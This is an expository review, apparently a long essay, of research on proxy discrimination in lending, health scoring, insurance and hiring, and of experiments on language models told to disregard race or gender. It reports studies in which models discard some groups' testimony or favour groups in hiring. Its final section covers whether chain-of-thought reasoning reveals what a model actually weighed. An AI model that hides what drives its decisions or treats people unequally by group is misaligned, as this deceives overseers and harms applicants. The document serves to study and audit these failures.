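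Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to how they repaid, Black borrowers and men got cheap loans and women got expensive ones.

The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a replacement on the same inputs. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. Adding estimated race and gender corrected both errors but raised overall accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.667 on the scale above. They estimate that using the corrected model would lower approvals for Black applicants by three percentage points, raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raise approvals for women by 1.5 points. Current fair-lending law forbids such a model, though *The Fair Lending Model* (2026)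 describes the US administration as actively dismantling that regime.

In the loan example, too, deleting the group column narrowed the gap in scores. The ban makes loans cheaper for a group that defaults more often than its members' other details suggest, and more expensive for a group that defaults less often than they suggest, as women did here.

Coots and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the profit gap. The first is that the platform deliberately sought lower returns from some groups. However, the target returns it set for each loan were higher for Black borrowers and men, which should have made those groups slightly more profitable. The second is that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. The researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate what would happen if every approved applicant took the loan they first asked for, and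 the same pattern appeared. They also found that at any given interest rate the platform actually charged, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and men more often than women. This suggests that the platform's own model makes the same errors as the replacement.

The weak point of this audit is its reliance on estimates of race based partly on where people live. Adding these estimates to the model also adds information about neighbourhoods, which may account for some of the correction. The audit also covers only people who received loans. According to the paper, a lender that refused minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass.

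### A test for each input

The most careful defence of screening inputs is *Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues. They accept that many useful inputs correlate with race or sex, but object to inputs that penalise qualified members of a protected group. Robert Bartlett later co-wrote the audit.

The idea comes from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1977. A prison system wanted guards who were strong enough for the job. It could not observe applicants' strength, so it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. A short woman would have been rejected even if she was strong enough. The court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but it rejected the height and weight rule because the prison system had not shown how closely those measurements tracked the strength the job needed.

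The *input accountability test* turns this reasoning into statistics. The developer first names the *target*, meaning the quality that the decision is really about, and establishes that it can justify unequal results. The developer then splits each input into a part that the target explains and a remainder:

height = a + b × strength + remainder

The developer must drop height if the remainder correlates with sex, but may otherwise use it, even if that means hiring fewer women.

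The prepaid phone from the loan example fails the test badly. Among people who repay, 44% have prepaid phones, compared with 56% of those who default. Based on each group's repayment rate, we would expect 48.8% of group A and 51.2% of group B to have one. The actual figures are 20% and 80%, which leaves remainders of −28.8 and +28.8 percentage points. Suppose the lender also asks about missed phone bills, and that in both groups 30% of repayers and 70% of defaulters have missed one. Then 46% of group A and 54% of group B have missed a bill, exactly as expected from the repayment rates. The remainders therefore average zero in each group, and the question passes the test even though it counts against group B more often.

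This is a much better rule than banning everything that correlates with race. It also requires more from a lender than accurate prediction. A neighbourhood can predict default quite well, but a lender that refuses everyone in it will turn away creditworthy people. Bartlett and colleagues note that courts have not accepted the correlation as an excuse for redlining. They also argue that many proposals to correct outcomes directly would probably not survive a legal challenge. Their test needs little more than the training data, with each person's protected attribute added.

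Bartlett and colleagues discuss several difficulties with their approach. The developer may not be able to observe the target, or may measure it badly. In a huge data set, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant. Screening inputs one at a time can also miss combinations.

Gillis thinks the test is too strict. She doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass, and if they failed, lenders might have to stop setting individual prices. Income, for example, fails if women earn less than men who repay equally well, which labour-market discrimination would cause.

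### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The test also depends on having the right target. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of an algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth, which hospitals used to direct resources to their sickest patients. It measured sickness by the cost of care. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were.

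Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect in a 2019 article in *Science*, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. At the score that automatically qualified patients for a programme of extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

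Neither banning race as an input nor including it would have fixed this. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so adding race would only have made it predict the wrong target more precisely. The input accountability test could also have approved every input if the developer had entered cost as the target. Changing the target helped. When the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group in a model that predicted cost and 27% in one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

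The main limits are that the patients came from one hospital and that the researchers counted illnesses from medical records. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, the true disparity is larger than the measured one.

### Race in X-rays

A lender can at least delete the race column from its data, but an X-ray has no such column. In a 2022 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, although human experts can't tell race from these images.

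The researchers found no simple explanation for how the models predicted race. Body mass index, breast density and patients' diseases were all much poorer predictors than the models. The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could barely recognise them as X-rays. A hospital that wanted to remove race from its images would therefore not know what to remove.

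However, the researchers trained these models to find race. Their success shows what Tschantz calls capacity, which a model trained to find pneumonia might never use. In a 2024 article in *Nature Medicine*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that disease-detection models whose internal states revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Correcting for this closed the gaps on data like the training data, but often not on data from other hospitals. This correlation across models is better evidence of use, but it doesn't show that race drove any particular diagnosis.

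### Insurance prices without sex

The European Union's ban on pricing insurance by sex came close to being a natural experiment. A 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states make exceptions where statistics supported them. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exceptions, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck them down. From December 21, 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices on new contracts because of their sex.

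Insurers could still use information that correlates with sex. The European Commission's guidance gave engine size as an example. Men tend to drive more powerful cars, but an insurer may charge more for a powerful car because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. This rule bans sex and pure stand-ins for it as inputs, but permits anything that predicts claims independently. A similar rule would exclude the prepaid phone but allow the missed phone bills.

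Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, looked for signs that British car insurers were using occupation as a stand-in for sex. He compared quotes for different occupations before and after the ban on pricing by sex. Among young drivers, he found signs that prices for jobs held mostly by men had risen relative to prices for jobs held mostly by women. Before the ban, insurers had less reason to use occupation this way because they could ask drivers their sex.

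The timing makes this more persuasive than a correlation between occupation and price. But insurers often revise their prices, and the ban applied to all of them at once, so a change in occupational pricing for some other reason would look much like a response to the ban.

### Hiring, and a hidden fact guessed from race

Deleting an attribute can hurt the group it is meant to protect. *Ignorance isn't bliss*, by Reid and O'Callaghan, illustrates this with invented job applicants, about two-thirds of them men. The women tend to have less experience than equally suitable men. A model given both experience and gender chose a group that was 27% women. Without gender, the share fell to 17% because, as in the music course example, the first model had used gender to adjust for women's shorter experience. Accuracy on past hiring decisions also fell, from 77% to 74%. Because the data are synthetic,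 the result shows only that such a reversal can happen.

"Ban the box" laws hide a fact from people instead of software. Many American job applications used to have a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal record. These laws make employers remove the box and ask about criminal records later, if at all. They aim to give people with records a better chance, and supporters also hoped to reduce racial gaps in employment.

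When the law hides criminal records from employers, race becomes a proxy for the record, whereas in lending race is the hidden input and ZIP code is the proxy. An employer who wants to avoid applicants with records, and who believes that Black men are more likely to have one, may reject Black men without records whom the criminal-record box on the application would have cleared.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested this by sending about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws there took effect. Agan and Starr randomly gave the applicants distinctively Black or white names and varied whether they had a felony conviction. Among employers that had used the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more afterwards. The experiment measured callbacks, not hires,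 for entry-level jobs in one region.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to compare employment in places that adopted these laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

This second finding is disputed. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how the original analysis recorded the laws. The result from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but the much larger American Community Survey no longer showed a detectable effect. An effect of that size should have been easier to detect in the larger survey, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to chance. Terry-Ann Craigie, using a different survey that follows individuals over time, found that the laws increased public-sector employment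 among people with convictions and found no sign of harm to young minority men.

I find the callback experiment convincing about the first stage of hiring, but I think the effect on overall employment is unsettled. Callbacks could change without changing overall employment, because a rejected applicant may find work with another employer and many employers never had a criminal-history box to remove.

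### Which designs can isolate a proxy

To show that a proxy caused a result, a study must change the proxy, or access to the hidden fact, while keeping everything else the same. Agan and Starr come closest to doing this. They assigned the names at random, so differences in callbacks between Black and white names are effects of the names. They measured the increase in this gap after the law by comparing callbacks over time, but employers that had never used the box provide a check on other changes in the job market. But the experiment doesn't show what employers were thinking, so the claim that they guessed about criminal records is an inference from the pattern of callbacks.

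Obermeyer and colleagues could also isolate the effect of the target, since they trained models on the same patients and changed only what the models predicted. Gillis could rerun her simulated lender with and without any given input to isolate that input's effect on the predictions. But race had no effect of its own on default in her simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how much a stand-in for race improves a real lender's predictions.

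The other designs establish less. Coots and colleagues found a gap that remained after the platform had excluded race and gender, and traced it to errors in predicted risk, but they did not identify an input that caused it. Their result suggests that the permitted inputs were incomplete stand-ins for race and gender, because perfect ones would have let the model correct the errors by itself. Gichoya and colleagues showed only that a proxy was available. McDonald's study and Doleac and Hansen's both relied on the timing of a legal change, which supports a causal claim only if nothing else at the time affected prices or employment differently for the groups being compared.

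Anyone with access to the software could run better tests than most of these studies did. A lender can run paired tests on its model with real applications, while testing its loan officers the same way would require thousands of fictitious applicants.

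## Experiments on language models told to disregard an attribute

A language model can process a whole job application, including the applicant's name and hobbies. An employer who wants the model to disregard race can leave the application unchanged and instruct the model to ignore race, or remove the name and other identifying details. Researchers have tried both, mostly in paired tests on résumés.

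### Adding an instruction

The first results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and varied the person's race and gender. The decisions differed much less by race and gender when the prompt added that it was really important for demographic characteristics not to influence them. Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues got a similar result that year using real résumés with the names changed.

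Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated these tests on newer models. They took 111 real résumés from the information technology sector, gave each one names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
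- a warning taken from Tamkin's study, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- a long statement of fairness principles

The instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else. Interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 3 percentage points in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and instruction.

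Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap exceeded 3 points in 23 of the 28 combinations. The table shows how many points higher the interview rate was for Black candidates than for white candidates with the same résumés.

| Model | Legal reminder | Tamkin's warning | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
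|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions. Each instruction gave the smallest gap for at least one model, so an employer would have had to test the wordings on its own model to find the best one. Women also had higher interview rates than men in most combinations, though by a smaller margin.

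The gap persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity in Meta's text, which they had suspected of causing it. Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before each decision removed most of the racial gap, until they also told the models that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Part of the early success may have come from easy decisions. Without the company details, Mistral accepted 87% of candidates, so there were few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted 40% and its gap became the largest of the seven, while Gemma-2 still accepted 80% and its gap stayed at about 2 points. Easy decisions can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 82% under the hidden-assumptions instruction and still had a gap of 7.5 points.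 But an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots has many borderline cases, so a test in which nearly everyone passes is weak evidence about that employer's results.

The experiment also didn't test the models in a realistic setting without an instruction. It shows that the instructions were not enough to remove the gap, but it can't show whether they narrowed it, had no effect, or pushed the models towards favouring Black candidates.

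Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared prompts with and without instructions. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on fictional applicants, each with a name, a degree, years of experience and a number of referrals. For each set of qualifications, they compared the decisions for Asian, Black, Latino and white names. Their bias score is 0 if the decision never depends on race, and 50 if every set of qualifications gets a yes for two races and a no for the other two.

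Gemma's score in the hiring task was 8.55 without an instruction. It rose by about 140%, to 20.34 when Nguyen and Tan added, "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion," and to 20.63 when they added that discrimination is illegal and unethical. With the other four instructions, Gemma rejected everybody, which resulted in a perfect score of 0. LLaMA's score fell from 26.79 to about 1 under most instructions because it accepted almost everybody.

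We can learn little from models this small about the ones that large employers use now, but the measurement problem applies to models of any size. A rule that compares only acceptance rates between races would approve a system that rejects every applicant, so an auditor must also check how many people it accepts and whether it can still distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

A milder approach is to assign the model a fair-minded role. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model acted once as an ordinary recruiter without bias training and once as a senior expert with formal fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The average gap was somewhat smaller in the expert role for three models and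 larger for two. The expert also had more experience and a more structured method than the recruiter, so the mention of fairness training may not have caused either change.

### Discarding the person along with the attribute

A model can avoid weighing a person's race by disregarding the description of race and using everything else the person provides, or by disregarding the person entirely. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models disregard the person.

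The experiment uses a guessing game with two urns, one mostly red chips and one mostly blue. The model has to work out which urn is in play. It gets one chip directly, and then a simulated participant draws another chip from the same urn and reports its colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. It has to rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1.

Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 70% of those in the blue urn are blue. A participant who reports the color of a drawn chip correctly 80% of the time will report red with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is the red one, and 0.38 if it is the blue one. If the two urns start out equally likely, a report of "red" should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the participant's stated reliability is 0.5, the report is equally likely under both urns and should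 leave the probability at 50%.

Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the participant, for example "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran 6,600 sessions in English on ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort had the widest racial gap. It discarded the reports of Black participants in 46% of sessions and those of white participants in 9%. The figure was 77% for a Black schoolboy, 17% for a white schoolboy and 13% for a participant without a description.

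When Luna did assess a report, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. An auditor who excluded the discarded reports would conclude that the model favours Black people. Counting each discarded report as 0.5 reverses the result:

Black participants: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

White participants: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

Equal overall averages can hide unequal treatment. Luna discarded the reports of Black male professors in 27% of sessions and those of white male professors in 10%, but both groups averaged 0.77 because Luna gave the Black professors higher trust scores when it assessed them.

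The other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report and rated Black participants slightly higher. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Terra discarded white participants' reports somewhat more often than Black participants'. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of the reports from both groups. A safety filter blocked over half of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions before the model answered, including 66% of those with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one.

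None of these sessions included an instruction to disregard race. Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that discourages models from using protected attributes. This is plausible, since Luna's explanations often cited impartiality, but the researchers did not compare versions of a model with and without such training. The pattern also depended on the word used for the group. Luna's explanations mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where it discarded a report from a "Black" participant. When Arnold and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in Spanish, the explanations never mentioned identity for *negro*, the direct translation, but did in 70% of cases for *afrodescendiente*. A learned ban that depends on vocabulary in this way will miss some members of the group it is meant to cover.

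They then tried an explicit ban on Luna at low reasoning effort, telling it to treat the description as irrelevant and to assess the participant like any other. Luna discarded between 63% and 93% of the reports from every group, including participants with no description at all. A warning that reports are not always accurate also made things worse, raising the share of discarded reports from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones.

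Feedback worked better than instructions. In a version with twelve rounds, the program scored each stated reliability by the formula

score = 1 − (stated reliability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one. Since 80% of the reports are true, always answering 0.8 earns an average of 0.84, and always answering 0.5 earns 0.75. After each round the program revealed whether the report had been true. In four of the five configurations tested, the gap between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Scoring without revealing the truth made most of the models discard more reports than before.

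This remedy requires someone to find out the truth soon after each decision. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The urn game is also far removed from hiring, and each description was tested in only 30 sessions per configuration. But the same failure could easily occur in practice, for example if an assistant that summarises witness statements or customer complaints left out some people's accounts and described the result as impartial.

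### Removing names and other identifiers

If instructions are unreliable, an employer can delete the name before the model receives the résumé. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested what the rest of the résumé reveals. They had an AI model write one neutral résumé, with no name, for each of 100 job advertisements from Singapore. They then created variations by adding a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. Five variations for each of the eight groups, plus the neutral original, made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total.

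The models they tested could tell the groups apart almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues report this as an *F1 score*, which combines two measures of accuracy. Suppose 100 of the résumés are Malay, and a model labels 110 résumés as Malay and is right about 95 of them. Its precision is 95/110, or 0.86, and its recall is 95/100, or 0.95. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

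which is 0.90 here, and a perfect model scores 1. Averaged over the groups, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

Different lines on the résumé revealed different attributes. With Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity with a score of about 0.97, and without them the score fell to 0.13. Languages revealed nothing about gender, with a score of 0.47. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. For gender, several weak proxies combined into a strong one, as with the loan applicant's prepaid phone and similar questions.

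Eighteen models then judged the résumés in two tests. In the head-to-head test, they compared each résumé with its neutral original for the same job. In the scoring test, they scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Résumés with markers of Chinese men did best overall, with an average rank of 1.3 out of eight groups in the head-to-head test and 2.3 in the scoring test. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked highest and Malay and Indian candidates lowest, and the order was fairly consistent across models. The differences were modest, with the best and worst groups on average 6 to 7 percentage points apart in their rate of wins or top scores.

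These figures don't measure how much discrimination anonymous applicants face in real life. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical markers, such as mosque volunteering for Malay candidates and baking for women, and human volunteers identified the groups about as well as the models did. Real résumés are more ambiguous. Some of the markers may also be relevant to the job, since a robotics club, for instance, suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues answer that the ranking was similar in occupations dominated by men and by women, and that when only the languages differed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. But an employer in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

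Karvonen and Marks ran a simpler test in the United States. They removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The prompts also kept the anti-bias instructions, so both kinds of ban were in force. When the prompts included Meta's company details, candidates from the historically Black colleges still got more interviews, by an average of 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. The alumni line therefore produced most of the gap seen with names on the résumés, which had been about 12 points for Mistral and 10 for Gemma.

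A college also signals prestige and location, so the gap could reflect something other than race. Karvonen and Marks derived an edit to the models' internal states from other text with explicit racial cues. This edit greatly reduced the gap, which is the best evidence that the gap reflects race.

Proxies can also enter a résumé when an AI system helps write it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, paired each profile with 40 different names, and had the models write résumés in German. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still predict whether the original name was male or female, with accuracies of 83% for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen 8B, compared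 with 50% for guessing. The most predictive word was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

An employer would be unlikely to think of deleting the word *Fachkraft*, and the applicants' own profiles contained no information about gender. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a hiring model would use the clue, so their result shows only that a proxy was available, as Gichoya's result did for race in X-rays.

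### How much weight the evidence supports

A paired test is usually harder to interpret when it varies a proxy than when it varies a name. If the decision changes when a candidate's languages change, the change may reflect bias or a sensible response to a useful skill. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how much weight the languages deserve.

In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) built a task with known correct answers, in which a model chooses which of two simulated patients should have priority. In the main version, each patient has twelve numerical fields with clinical names. Eight of them always help determine the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies whose values shift with the patient's group, which never appears in the prompt. Wu and Xiao set how much the proxies contribute to risk, and can set it to zero. The prompt also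 contains eighty other patients with their risk scores, so the model can work out which fields matter.

The experiment measures reliance by replacing only one patient's four proxy values with those the same patient would have had as a member of the other group. That patient's eight remaining fields and the other patient in the pair stay the same. The test covers 99 pairs, each shown in both orders so that a preference for the first patient listed can't affect the result.

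reliance = share of choices for the patient with group 1's proxy values − share with group 0's values

If the model chooses the patient 60% of the time with one set of values and 39% with the other, its reliance is 21 percentage points.

Wu and Xiao compare this figure with two references. The first is the true rule that generated the risk scores, which shows what someone with complete knowledge would do. The second is a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for each field, fitted to the same eighty examples. The regression is a fairer comparison for the model, because eighty examples aren't enough to determine the true rule exactly.

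When the proxies predicted nothing, both references had an average reliance of zero. Reliance was about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Unlike the statistical method, the language models had not learned from the examples that the four fields were useless.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until they accounted for about a third of the variation in risk. The regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points. For each point of that rise, the language models' reliance rose by 0.05 points, pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen. A model that adjusted as much as the regression would have risen by 1. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported none and 21 when it supported 23, so an auditor who ran only the second test would have found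 nothing wrong.

The fields' labels explain part of this. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
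| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

All four models relied more on the attribute when it had ordered levels, although DeepSeek's difference was small enough to be chance. This is probably because the models treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. If so, a model will favour any group whose members tend to have higher levels, even without information about who belongs to it. Income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores are also ordered, and they often correlate with race.

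The fields' names also affected how much Sonnet relied on them. Without the eighty examples, its reliance fell by about 21 points when Wu and Xiao relabelled the proxies as characteristics of neighbourhoods and occupations. This could be learned caution about sensitive topics, but some of the new names also changed the meaning, since a high "community health index" suggests less need for care. When they put the examples back, Sonnet's reliance on the relabelled fields returned to 18.6 points. Any caution therefore disappeared, even though the examples should have reinforced it by showing that the fields were useless.

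Wu and Xiao also used real hospital records from 43,355 American patients with diabetes. Sonnet had to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were type of insurer and source of admission. These categories have no natural order, and they had no weight in the rule that defined risk. Replacing them with ones typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs.

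This near-zero result fits the explanation based on ordered fields, but it doesn't show that the model ignores insurers. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the replacement didn't change the patient's categories. Wu and Xiao then changed the insurer in every case from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and gave Medicaid some real predictive value. Sonnet's choices moved by 40 points, though the true rule supported a change of only 10. A proxy can therefore have a tiny average effect across a population but a large effect on a particular patient.

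When the prompt stated the scoring rule with the weight of each field, Sonnet applied the rule and its reliance on the proxies fell to zero. Wu and Xiao checked this only for Sonnet with six fields. The result suggests that telling a model what to weigh, and how much, works better than telling it what to disregard. But an employer who can write down all the weights could do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Language models are useful in hiring mainly for material such as covering letters, for which nobody can write such a rule.

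### What an optimal predictor would do

An optimal predictor gives a proxy only as much weight as its predictive value justifies, as the lender's model did with the prepaid phone. Wu and Xiao's models gave weight to fields that couldn't improve their accuracy, and hardly any more weight to those fields when they could. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues cover only optimal policies, so this result doesn't contradict them. Nobody trained Wu and Xiao's models to rank these patients. The models learned general habits, such as treating higher numbers as more serious, from huge amounts of text and later training.

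For a language model, then, an auditor can't show that a field is harmless by showing that it predicts nothing. The remedies from the mathematical work may not work for language models either. Pope and Sydnor's method depends on how a regression responds to the group column. Adding a person's race to a prompt might not make a language model rely less on the person's neighbourhood, and Wu and Xiao didn't test this because they never put the group in the prompt.

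If a language model uses a field because of how it looks, changing the field's appearance may help the model disregard it. Replacing ordered levels with arbitrary codes, for example, takes very little work. The same change would make no difference to a regression that already treats the levels as separate categories. It would also remove useful information when the order matters, so an employer would have to check its effect on accuracy.

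### Why the studies find different directions of bias

The experiments differ on which groups models favour. Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for Black and female candidates, Tan and colleagues found one for Chinese and Caucasian men, and Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. In Nguyen and Tan's experiments, Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants, while LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino ones. Earlier findings also differ. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Haozhe An and colleagues in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

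The studies used different tasks. An interview decision and a salary estimate may draw on different associations in the training text, and the same model could in principle recommend more women for interview and suggest lower pay for them. The researchers also signalled identity differently. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but they also described women with phrases such as "people manager" and men with phrases such as "technical lead". When they tested the wording separately from the name and pronouns on 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name and pronouns raised it detectably in only four. A study that changed only names would have found a smaller advantage for men, or none.

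The studies also differ in country, occupations and choice of comparison. Tan and colleagues compared each group with a résumé that had no personal section. Karvonen and Marks compared Black and white versions directly and included an anti-discrimination instruction in every prompt. No study has run the same models through all these variations, so nobody knows how much each one contributes. An employer therefore can't rely on a standard correction, such as adding a few points to every woman's score, because it would make the bias worse wherever the model already favours women.

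All the tests are artificial to some degree. Nguyen and Tan describe each applicant with a name and a few qualifications. AI models wrote the résumés for Tan's and Leininger's studies. Karvonen and Marks used real résumés and real company descriptions, but left out the detailed job description that a real recruiter would have. None of the studies followed actual applicants through an employer's system, where a person may review the model's choices.

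Many of the models are also old. Keita and colleagues included GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and Karvonen and Marks used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, already have successors, which may or may not share the problem. In the urn game, models from the same developer ranged from never discarding a report to discarding most of them, and raising a model's reasoning effort sometimes widened the racial gap. An employer that upgrades its model therefore needs to run the paired tests again, with its own job descriptions and a realistic number of places.

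## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what it weighed

Paired tests require an employer to run many altered copies of its applications through a model. Most current language models can write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An employer who has told a model to disregard race could search that text for reasons involving race, which takes less work than paired tests but is only reliable if the model writes down what affects its decision.

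### Searching for influences that go unmentioned

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated test for *unverbalized biases*, attributes that shift a model's decisions although the model rarely cites them as reasons. By "bias" they mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. They tested seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the 12B and 27B sizes of Gemma 3) on three tasks: choosing candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students to university.

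To find attributes to check, the program first sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity. It gives three from each group to a language model, which lists attributes that might sway a biased reader, such as religion or tone of writing. The model isn't given the decisions, so it can't pick attributes that merely happen to match them.

Another model then writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. For example, it might change a candidate's gender by replacing "Neil" with "Neila" and leaving the rest of the résumé alone. A further model looks for unintended changes, and this check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.

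The model under test decides both versions of each application, and the researchers apply *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs whose decisions differ. Some pairs will differ by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But if the attribute has no effect, those differences should favor each version about equally often, like coin tosses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs differ, and the version that mentions a minority religion gets the better decision in 70 of them.

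effect size = (70 − 30) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points

A fair coin produces a split of 70 to 30 or more uneven less than once in 10,000 sets of 100 tosses. The program tests dozens of attributes, so a few would pass an ordinary test by luck. To prevent this, the researchers divide the usual 5% allowance for false alarms by the number of attributes. With 80 attributes, a split passes only if chance would produce one at least as uneven less than once in 1,600 tries, and 70 to 30 still passes.

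Finally, another model reads the reasoning for the pairs that differ and checks whether it cites the attribute as a reason. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. If the model under test cites the attribute in more than 30% of these cases, the researchers exclude that attribute. To save money, they also exclude in advance any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.

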